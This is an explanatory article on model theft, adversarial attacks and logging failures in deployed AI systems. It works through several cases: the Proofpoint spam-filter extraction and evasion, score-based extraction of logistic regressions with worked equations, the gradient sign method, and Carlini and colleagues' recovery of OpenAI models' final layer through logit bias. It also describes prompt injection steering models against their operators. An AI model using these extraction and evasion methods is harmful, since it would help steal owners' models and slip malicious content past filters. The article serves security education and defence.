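# Model theft, adversarial attacks and insufficient logging in deployed AI systems

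## The three security concerns and the systems they apply to

Model theft, adversarial attacks and insufficient logging are three security problems of deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Model theft is copying a model without its owner's consent, either by taking its files or by querying it and building an imitation from the answers. In an adversarial attack, someone gives a model an input designed to make it answer wrongly or do something its operator does not want. Logging is insufficient when records are missing, incomplete, unprotected or not kept long enough, or when nobody reads them, so the operator cannot detect an attack or reconstruct it later.

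Model theft and adversarial attacks are actions by an attacker, while insufficient logging is a weakness in the system that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. A company can have this weakness for years without noticing, and it lets theft and adversarial attacks go undetected.

### From the request to the reply

When a customer asks a shop's customer-service assistant "Where is my refund?", the shop's software combines the message with the shop's standing instructions and sends both to a model, which often runs on another company's computers. The software does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The model here is a large language model (LLM), which learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. What it learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. The model consists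 of these weights and its architecture, which is the plan of the calculations that use them. Anyone who has both can run the model on suitable hardware.

The model's weights don't contain this shop's refund policy, so the software searches the shop's documents, finds the relevant passage and adds it to the text the model reads. The model may then request a tool call, a single action by outside software, such as looking up an order or sending an email. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an AI agent. Some models also produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work through the task before the final answer. The customer receives a two-sentence answer about a refund, and the software may also have written a log, a stored record of who asked, which documents it fetched, which tools ran and what the results were.

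Theft can happen in two places along this path. An intruder or an employee can copy the weights from the machines that store them. An outsider without access to those machines can instead send the API a large number of questions and train another model, called a surrogate model, on the answers. This is known as model extraction. OWASP's *LLM10*, the first entry on the subject from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, described both routes and added that extraction only ever produces a partial copy of a language model. Developers also routinely train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation, which becomes theft when the owner of the larger model hasn't agreed.

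Adversarial inputs can enter through anything the model reads. To attack a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", an attacker alters an input until the model puts it in the wrong category. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the attack evasion. The usual attack on a language model is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The instructions don't have to come from the customer. They can be in a supplier's invoice in the shop's document store, which the model reads if the search retrieves it. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, interviewed by the security vendor ReversingLabs, attributes the problem to the design of language models. Unlike databases, which can separate commands from data, a language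 model receives both in one stream of text, so defences can make an injection less likely but can't rule it out.

Extraction and deception therefore both work through a system's inputs. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, groups evasion, prompt injection and model exfiltration together because in each case the attacker sends crafted inputs to a running system. Theft of the weight files is an exception because it requires no crafted input, and API limits offer no protection against it.

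### What an attacker knows and what an attacker wants

Security researchers describe an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses "capabilities" for what the attacker can alter or feed in, and sorts goals by which property of the system is harmed. Copying a model harms confidentiality, making it give wrong outputs harms integrity, and making the whole system useless harms availability. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts eleven types of attack by the same properties. This scheme has no separate category for avoiding detection, though an attacker may well want that in addition to a copy or a wrong output.

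Knowledge varies independently of the goal, and it changes how hard the work is:

- An attacker who has the weights (white-box access) can calculate which small change to an input will push the output furthest in the wrong direction. For this attacker there is nothing left to steal.
- An attacker who sees scores, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, learns from every query how close the last attempt came. Scores also make copying easier, since one answer with probabilities carries more information than the bare answer. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* accordingly advises operators to restrict or blur them.
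- An attacker who sees only text, or only a category, learns least from each query and generally has to ask more.

Seeing outputs without weights or code is black-box access, whether or not the outputs include scores.

The three concerns are connected because an attacker with limited access to a model can extract a surrogate, use full white-box knowledge of it to develop adversarial inputs, and then try the successful ones on the original. Inputs that deceive one model often deceive a similar one. In its first entry on model theft, OWASP warned that a thief could experiment on a stolen model undetected before attacking the real system. However good the operator's logs are, they will contain only the queries used to build the copy and perhaps the final attack, not the testing in between.

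Two terms are easy to misread. In the research literature, "adversarial machine learning" is the name of the whole field, including theft and tampering with training data, so a survey about it covers more than crafted inputs. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of individual attempts that reach the attacker's goal, or the share of attacked scenarios in which at least one attempt does. An attacker who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has a rate of 10% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

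### Recording, alerting and responding

People often say "logging" when they mean three separate jobs. Recording means storing events. Alerting means noticing that some of the recorded events look wrong and telling someone, which a person or a program can do. Responding means acting on the alert, such as by blocking an account, revoking a password, shutting off a tool or preserving the evidence.

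Logging, alerting and response can each fail while the other two work. Suppose one account sends a shop's AI assistant 40,000 questions in a night to copy its model. If the software doesn't store account names, nobody can tell that the questions came from one account. If it stores them but no rule flags unusual volume, nobody is alerted. If an alert does go out but nobody on duty is allowed to suspend a paying customer, the extraction still finishes.

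The conditions in OWASP's *A09:2021*, the logging entry of its list for web applications, can be grouped into recording, alerting and response, though the entry doesn't sort them this way. Recording problems include failed logins and high-value transactions that leave no entry, error messages too vague to use, and logs stored only on the local machine, where an intruder may reach them. Alerting problems include logs that nobody monitors and security tests that set off no alarm. For response, the entry recommends escalation procedures and an incident plan. In one of its examples, the operator of a children's health plan website learned from an outside party that an attacker had accessed the records of more than 3.5 million children. Because the site had no logging or monitoring, nobody was able to date the breach, which could have been running for over seven years.

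Logging more can also create security problems. *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025*, published by MITRE, the US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, groups Insufficient Logging with the opposite fault of writing sensitive information into log files. It also includes failing to clean text before logging it, which lets an attacker forge entries. An AI assistant faces both problems because its most useful records are customers' messages and text from strangers.

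In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) proposed that operators test whether their logging is sufficient by carrying out the attacks they fear on their own systems and checking that someone can trace the logged events back to the attack. They also wanted those events in a format that ordinary security-monitoring software can read. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues for audit logs that cover an application's whole workflow, on the grounds that language models create more places to attack and need their own incident detection. In the refund example, a log of only the question and the reply would not show an injection in the invoice. The operator would also need to know which document the software fetched and which tool calls followed. The European Union's AI Act also requires record-keeping for some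 AI systems.

### Where the rankings place them

OWASP's lists, which developers and auditors use widely, only partly support ranking these three as the top concerns.

| OWASP list | Model theft | Prompt injection | Logging failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM applications, 2023 | own entry, 10th | 1st | no entry |
| LLM applications, 2025 | part of Unbounded Consumption, 10th | 1st | no entry |
| LLM applications, 2026 | part of Unbounded Consumption, 6th | 1st | no entry |
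| Web applications, 2021 and 2025 | outside the list's subject | outside the list's subject | 9th |

Only the OWASP (2023) list gave model theft its own entry, in last place. In the 2025 edition, OWASP folded it into Unbounded Consumption, a category for applications that let users run the model without limit, whether to crash it, run up its owner's bill or clone it. The first examples in the 2023 entry were a break-in at the store of model files and a disgruntled employee who leaks them. The 2025 examples leave these out and cover floods of queries, imitation through the API and side channels (indirect leaks of information from a running system). The 2025 entry still recommends access controls for model files, but stealing a copy of the weights fits the category badly because it doesn't involve running the model.

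The rise from tenth to sixth in 2026 isn't much evidence about theft either. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the category rose after OWASP recast it around cost, since an attacker can now trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. The definition still includes cloning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

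Logging has never had its own entry in OWASP's lists for language-model applications, where it appears among the remedies, and the ten categories that SC Media gives for 2026 don't include it either. It does have an entry in OWASP's list for web applications, which ranked it tenth in 2017, ninth in 2021, and ninth again in 2025 under the new name "Logging & Alerting Failures". That ranking is based largely on practitioners' opinions. OWASP explained in 2021 that practitioners had ranked it third in a survey, while public vulnerability catalogues had little data on it because a missing log is hard to test for from outside.

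Prompt injection is the only one of these problems that can clearly be called a "top" concern, and its ranking rests mainly on a vote. The edition that OWASP (2026) published in August was the first to weigh practitioners' opinions against a record of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automatic classifiers to find the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted to prevent one noisy year of data from outweighing the views of hundreds of practitioners, while still letting a wide gap between the vote and the incidents change an entry's rank.

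Prompt injection had such a gap, and would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if injections succeeded and the victims' logs held too little to recognise them. Reported incidents alone can't show which explanation is correct. Counts of blocked attempts would help support OWASP's. Companies that sell AI security are among the project's sponsors, according to its announcement (OWASP, 2026), which is a reason to want those counts, though not evidence that the sponsors influenced the vote. The argument for ranking prompt injection high anyway is that the weakness is present wherever a model reads text from strangers, and that a successful injection is much more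 harmful when agents can send email or change files.

These rankings cover language-model applications, so they leave out adversarial examples against image classifiers and spam filters. The surveys cover those attacks.

### What practitioners have reported since 2020

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most of them large and in security-sensitive fields, and asked each which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, the corruption of training data, which isn't one of the three concerns. Six chose model stealing, the second most common answer, and two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, so one organisation was counted twice.) Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 had no suitable tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst worried more about phishing and malware and said adversarial machine learning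 "looks futuristic".

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and 17.3% said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Many of the incidents they described were data breaches or hijacked computing power, or were too vague to classify. Only five were attacks on machine learning, two of poisoning and three of evasion, and two of the evasion cases were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted were intentional. Nobody described a stolen model. Asked about pressing security challenges before any attack had been named, respondents mentioned poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. Once model stealing had been described to them, those who found it relevant mostly spoke of lost intellectual property or of competitors getting good results cheaply. Those who dismissed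 it mostly said that their particular use made it pointless.

In their later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners, recruited between April and July 2023, what outsiders could access. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could query the model and see its outputs but could not access the training data or the weights; in 25.1%, they could access nothing. White-box evasion, which requires access to the model itself, was possible in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and about the same share set no limit, while only about 12% allowed between 100 and 100,000. Yet 25 of the 40 published model-stealing attacks in their comparison needed a number of queries in that middle range.

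The authors conclude that research often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice. That is fair for the average company in the sample, but a model with no query limit is open to all 40 attacks. The sample also leaves out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. A company that sells access to a language model wants customers to send it many queries, so it probably resembles the group without query limits more than the rest.

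These surveys are now old, and there is little newer independent evidence. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports the same mismatch between research on attacks, which mostly concerns evasion, and practitioners, who worry most about poisoning and model theft. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues at two American universities ran a new survey, but of only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. People with education or work experience in cybersecurity were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no detectable difference. These results are at most a hint, because they come from six statistical tests on 12 people. Neither cybersecurity result (p-values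 of 0.017 and 0.035) meets the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that six tests call for.

The hint agrees with a finding from Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, which had a large enough sample to test it. Practitioners who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them, but those who had seen their own systems circumvented were no more concerned than others. If concern depends more on what people have studied than on what has happened to them, a ranking that gives a vote three-quarters of the weight will partly reflect which attacks the voters have learned about.

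## An email filter that was copied and then evaded

Few of the practitioners in those surveys could describe an attack on their own models, but security researchers have attacked several commercial products and published the results. In September 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, consultants at Silent Break Security, showed that they could copy the spam-scoring model of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that checks a company's incoming mail before passing it to the company's mail server. They used the copy to find wording that the real filter scored as safer.

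In *42*, Landers and Pearce (2019) advertised their talk at the DerbyCon security conference as a session on how red teams, the people companies hire to attack them as a test, could use machine learning. The code they released had a narrower purpose, which *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes as attacking the filter by "stealing scored datasets" and building a "copy-cat model for abuse".

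### Building the copy

The filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, technical lines that mail programs normally hide. A sender usually can't read the headers of an email once it reaches someone else's inbox, but according to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the technique depended on bounce messages. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, and the customer hadn't set the filter to reject such mail, the mail server behind the filter sent back a notice that still contained the score headers. An attacker could therefore get scores for test emails by sending them to invented addresses.

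According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. They used simple correlation to pick the score that best tracked an email's overall safety. This score, "mlxlogscore", generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail. They then trained a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of simple calculations, to predict that score from a bag of words. A bag of words records which words a message contains but not their order.

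With the copy on their own machine, the researchers could test as much wording as they liked without sending any emails. They found that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among the terms associated with good scores, while "software", "99" and "unsub" were among those associated with bad ones. "Unsub" makes sense because bulk mail has unsubscribe links. "Tyson" is less predictable, and presumably got its value by accident from the emails used to train the filter or the copy. The researchers then used these findings to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave them better scores.

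### What the attack achieved

The flaw entered the US government's public vulnerability database on 30 March 2020. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2020), lists it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for software that compares two things wrongly. The category fits poorly because the filter had not malfunctioned. The headers were meant to show customers how the filter had scored their mail.

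MITRE describes the result as a bypass of the live system. Proofpoint disputed most of what that suggests, saying that mlxlogscore was an interim value the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses or malware. It said the "vast majority" of customers ran a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy built from a batch of old scores wouldn't match it. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

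These points are reasonable, but they come from the vendor, and Proofpoint listed every version of Email Protection as affected. Pearce and Landers still showed that an outsider could imitate a commercial model's scoring and use the imitation to improve a malicious email's score. Neither MITRE nor NIST reports how many such emails reached an inbox, so it's unclear how well the attack would have worked against a customer with all of Proofpoint's defences switched on.

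Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7 out of 10 (low). *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same score and also a 4.3 (medium) under an older version of the rating system. Proofpoint's rating includes a small loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, so it covers the copying but not the evasion that the copy made possible.

Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which makes the filter reject mail to nonexistent addresses and so prevents the bounces. Customers could also remove the score headers, a step Proofpoint called optional.

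### Solving a model from its scores

Three years before the talk, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, had shown why scores are so useful to someone copying a model. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common method for sorting inputs into two categories. It describes each input by a set of numbers called features, such as how often a certain word occurs. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and converts the sum z into a probability p:

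z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who has p can reverse the conversion and recover z by calculating the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each answer that includes a probability therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

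Take a spam filter with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5, none of which the attacker knows. Three queries recover the whole model:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | about 0.62 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | about 0.92 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | about 0.38 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The query at (0, 0) gives the bias directly. Subtracting it from the other two log-odds leaves 2 and −1.

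Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on a range of datasets in this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same category as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities were practically identical. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on how much data the owner used for training, so an expensive model can be very cheap to copy. On Amazon's machine-learning service, the researchers copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. (They had trained the target themselves, in their own account, as a stand-in for a victim's.)

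A neural network's equations are non-linear and cannot be solved directly in this way. The attacker can instead train a copy by starting with a guess at the weights and adjusting them until the copy's scores match the target's. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised the agreement to 99.96%.

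Pearce and Landers did much the same with less information. Tramèr and colleagues mostly knew what type of model they were attacking, or could test a few guesses, and they built a copy of the same type. A surrogate for Proofpoint's filter only had to predict its scores, so it didn't need the same weights or even the same architecture.

Scores can also reveal models that can't be recovered by solving equations. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether its size is above 40, until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same confidence value, so the value identifies the leaf. An attacker can vary one feature at a time, see when the confidence changes, and narrow down the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on the BigML service and recovered every path of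 a 26-leaf tree, trained on credit data, in 1,150 queries.

These services are a decade old and the models are tiny by current standards, but researchers have since used related algebra to recover one layer of commercial language models.

### Finding an input the model gets wrong

Once the attacker has the weights of the two-feature filter, evading it takes one more calculation. Suppose the filter blocks any email with a spam probability above 0.5, which is equivalent to log-odds above 0. An email with features (1, 1) has log-odds of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a spam probability of about 0.82. The attacker wants to bring the log-odds down to 0 while changing each feature as little as possible.

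The best way to evade the filter is to move every feature against the sign of its weight. The weight on x₁ is positive and the weight on x₂ is negative, so the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises x₂ by 0.5. The new input (0.5, 1.5) has log-odds of 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, exactly on the decision boundary, and any larger step gets the email through.

A step of size ε in every feature lowers the log-odds by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The sum tends to grow with the number of features. If a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, the sum is 100, and a step of only 0.015 lowers the log-odds by the same 1.5. Images have many thousands of pixel values, which is one reason a change too small to notice can reverse a classifier's answer.

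A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the signs. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each feature changes, starting from one particular input. Training a network requires gradients anyway, so standard software will calculate them for anyone who has the model. If L is the model's error on an input x with the correct label y, the altered input is:

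x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which dates from 2014. It gives exactly the step above when applied to the two-feature filter. In a network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so many later attacks take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

An attacker has less freedom to alter an email than a digital image, because text can't be changed in steps as small as pixel values can, and the edited email must still carry its malicious link. A practical way to attack a text filter is to add harmless words. Lowd and Meek described such "good word attacks" on spam filters as early as 2005.

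Programs are even harder to alter, because a careless change can break them. In an exercise that MITRE dates to 2021, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of their own malware detectors. They scanned a collection of clean and malicious files with the product and trained surrogate models on its verdicts. The product extracted each file's features on the user's computer before sending them to a model in the cloud, so the researchers could also work out which features the model used. They then used a gradient-based algorithm to alter the malware until it got past the surrogate, while keeping the malicious part intact. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector.

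### Whether the trick works on the original

Kaspersky's team relied on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool others, so they didn't need gradients from the real detector.

The two-feature filter shows why a rough copy may be good enough. Suppose the attacker's copy has weights of 1.6 and −1.3 and a bias of 0.7. All three numbers are wrong, but the weights have the right signs, so the attacker still lowers x₁ and raises x₂. Changing each feature by 0.35 moves the email at (1, 1) just past the copy's boundary. On the real filter, the same change only lowers the log-odds to 0.45, and the email is still blocked. Changing each feature by 0.6 lowers them to −0.3, and the email gets through. An attacker with an imperfect copy is therefore more likely to succeed by pushing well past the copy's boundary.

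If the surrogate instead had a small positive weight on x₂, the attacker would lower both features, but lowering x₂ makes the email look more like spam to the real filter. A step of 0.5 would reduce the real log-odds from 1.5 to only 1.0. Transfer fails in this way when the surrogate has learned the wrong direction for features that affect the original's output, or relies on features that the original does not use.

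Models trained for the same task usually share many of these directions because they learned from similar examples. A surrogate trained on the original's answers is even more likely to share them. Tramèr and colleagues describe an experiment from the same year in which Papernot and colleagues trained substitute networks that matched their targets on only about 80% of inputs. Adversarial examples made on these substitutes still transferred to the targets with high probability. MITRE also records a 2020 exercise in which researchers at Berkeley built imitations of commercial translation services and used them to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran drop sentences or produce vulgar output.

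More recent measurements on images show how much an attack's success depends on both the model used to craft it and the model it targets. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tested images crafted on four convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small patches of an image. A basic attack fooled those same four networks on 99% to 100% of images. The images fooled four other models 32% to 68% of the time. Those models were all based at least partly on transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly. Success rates against five defences varied even more, from 21% to 94%.

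How often adversarial examples transfer between two models also depends on which one they were made on. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), examples made on a transformer fooled a convolutional network much more often than the other way around.

It's less clear whether attackers should choose surrogates that are themselves hard to fool. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 32 pairings of ordinary image models and found that transferred examples cut the targets' accuracy to 32.9% on average. Examples made on models with adversarial training, which learn from adversarial examples to resist them, lowered accuracy further. Yet *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by robustness and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred, with correlations from −0.5 to 0.5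 depending on the attack. Both findings can be true, since adversarial training might make a surrogate more useful even if making an already defended model more robust adds nothing.

Some published transfer rates are probably too high as well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that, under a common test setup, the choice of surrogate alone can produce a high rate that overstates how well an attack transfers. These image figures don't apply directly to a copied spam filter, because the benchmarks mostly pair separately trained models, whereas Pearce and Landers trained their surrogate on the target's scores. Words are also harder to adjust than pixels.

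### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Keeping the score private and returning only "spam" or "not spam" slows copying, but an attacker can still find the decision boundary by searching for it.

On the two-feature filter, (0, 0) is spam and (0, 1) isn't, so the boundary passes between them. Testing the midpoint and halving the interval ten times locates it to within a thousandth, at (0, 0.5). A similar search between (0, 1) and (1, 1) finds another boundary point at (0.25, 1). The line through these two points is the filter's decision boundary. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and −1 or 4 and −2, because doubling the weights and the bias doesn't change how any email is classified. This doesn't matter for evasion, which only requires the boundary. The search takes a little over 20 queries instead of three.

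Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference on larger models. The figures are average numbers of queries:

| Target | With scores | Categories only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several categories | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The neural network copies made without scores were also slightly worse, agreeing with the original on about 99% of test inputs instead of more than 99.9%. At Amazon's 2016 price, 108,200 queries would have cost about eleven dollars. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a neural network this way would save money for someone who only wanted to avoid paying for queries, but someone trying to get malware past a detector can afford to spend much more.

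Cryptographers have since tried to recover the exact parameters of neural networks from only the categories they output. A 2025 Eurocrypt paper showed that this was possible in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found an exception in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. Networks are made of units called neurons, which are active for some inputs and inactive for others. If a neuron is almost always active, the attacker has to find a rare input that switches it off, and such inputs become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper. The paper also proposes a partial workaround, which recovers the missing information from later layers. Research on the problem continues, most recently in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*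 (2026). Deep networks may therefore resist exact copying when their owners hide the scores, but a surrogate can be far from exact and still help an attacker evade the original.

Rounding the scores is a weaker remedy. If the two-feature filter rounded its scores to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, which put the boundary in almost the same place. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on logistic regressions with several categories, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from categories alone. Rounding worked better against decision trees, because it can give different leaves the same confidence value. On most of the classification trees they tested, rounding to three or four decimal places seriously weakened the attack.

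A query limit works much better when the scores are also hidden. Some practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' later survey allowed fewer than 100 queries, which is enough to copy the average logistic regression from its scores but far too few to copy it from categories alone. An attacker can get around such a limit by opening more accounts, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring each account separately fails when someone spreads the queries over hundreds of accounts that all behave like ordinary customers. An email filter is more exposed, because strangers can write to it from any number of addresses. Its operator could at least count messages to nonexistent recipients, which would have been a clue in the Proofpoint case.

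Proofpoint argued that several detection engines, updated often, are harder to copy and deceive than one. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that combinations of models would resist extraction better, but didn't test it. Real attacks provide some evidence that combining models helps against evasion. In December 2022, according to MITRE, researchers at Norton found, in a commercial detector's logs, phishing pages on which attackers had altered company logos by hand. The pages got past the model for detecting imitated brands, but other models in the same product flagged them.

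Criminals also pad emails with harmless material. CyberScoop reports that the security firm Egress examined 40 attacks on US organisations in which the senders had added random text, links or blank space, apparently hoping that a language-based filter would classify the whole message as safe. An attacker can do this by guesswork, without seeing the filter's scores or training a copy of it, so hiding scores and limiting queries would do little to prevent it.

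## Recovering one layer of production language models through their API

The equation-solving that copied whole logistic regressions fails on a large language model, which has billions of parameters and many non-linear steps. But the model's last step is linear, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used this to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models and the size of that layer in three others. Nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model through its API.

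### Why the scores reveal the model's width

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary:

z = W · g

This gives one score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

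The vocabulary size V is much larger than the hidden dimension h. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

Take a tiny model with V = 4 and h = 2. The table gives its matrix W and the logits for three different texts:

| Token | Row of W | Text 1, g = (1, 2) | Text 2, g = (3, 1) | Text 3, g = (5, 5) |
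|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further column would also be a mixture of the first two, because every g is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W keeps the proportions. All the columns therefore lie in a two-dimensional plane, even though each has four entries.

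The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. As the attacker collects more columns, the rank rises until it reaches h, which it can't exceed. It would stay below h only if the rows of W or the hidden vectors left a dimension unused.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into separate patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. The three columns above have singular values of about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. In a real model, the zeros become very small numbers, and h is the number of singular values before the sudden drop.

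This method was tested on six open models, whose true sizes are public. For five of them, it gave the right size or missed it by one. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, it gave 757. The researchers inspected the model and found that it uses only 757 dimensions at its normal numerical precision.

### Recovering the matrix

The columns also contain most of the information in W. In the example, the attacker can keep the first two columns as a substitute for W, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This substitute equals W multiplied by a 2-by-2 matrix G, whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker never sees the hidden vectors, so can't undo the multiplication. SVD produces a substitute of the same kind from all the collected columns at once, which makes it more precise:

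W̃ = W · G

More queries can't completely remove this uncertainty, because replacing W with W · G and adjusting the earlier layers to compensate would leave the logits exactly the same. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can in principle narrow G down to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns, but the calculation is too large for production models.

G is small compared with W. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and h = 4,096, W contains about 410 million numbers and G about 17 million.

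### Getting full scores from a restricted API

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the logits of up to 300 tokens by as much as 100, using a setting called logit bias. Developers use this setting to block unwanted words or restrict a model to a fixed set of answers.

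With both features, an attacker could read any logit. A log-probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. Suppose the tiny model's API shows only the top two tokens. For text 1 these are C and B, and D is hidden. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to D, and the API now returns about −0.001 for D and −7.001 for C. D is 7 ahead of C with the bias, so without it D's logit is 3 below C's.

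When an API returns five log-probabilities, the attacker uses one as the reference and learns four new logits per query. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each full column therefore takes 25,000 queries, and a model with h = 4,096 requires more than 4,096 columns, or over 100 million queries. Finding h alone takes only a little over 4 million queries, because the attacker needs the logits of just slightly more than h tokens in each column. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number further by using logit bias to make the model repeat one token many times, since each repetition came with its own log-probabilities.

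### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI permitted the researchers to attack five models it offered on 1 January 2024 and confirmed that all five sizes they found were correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
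| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The often-quoted "under $2,000" for gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore an estimate for the cheaper of two versions. The researchers didn't extract W from the last three models, to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights had root mean square errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 with the best possible G. In the researchers' tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02.

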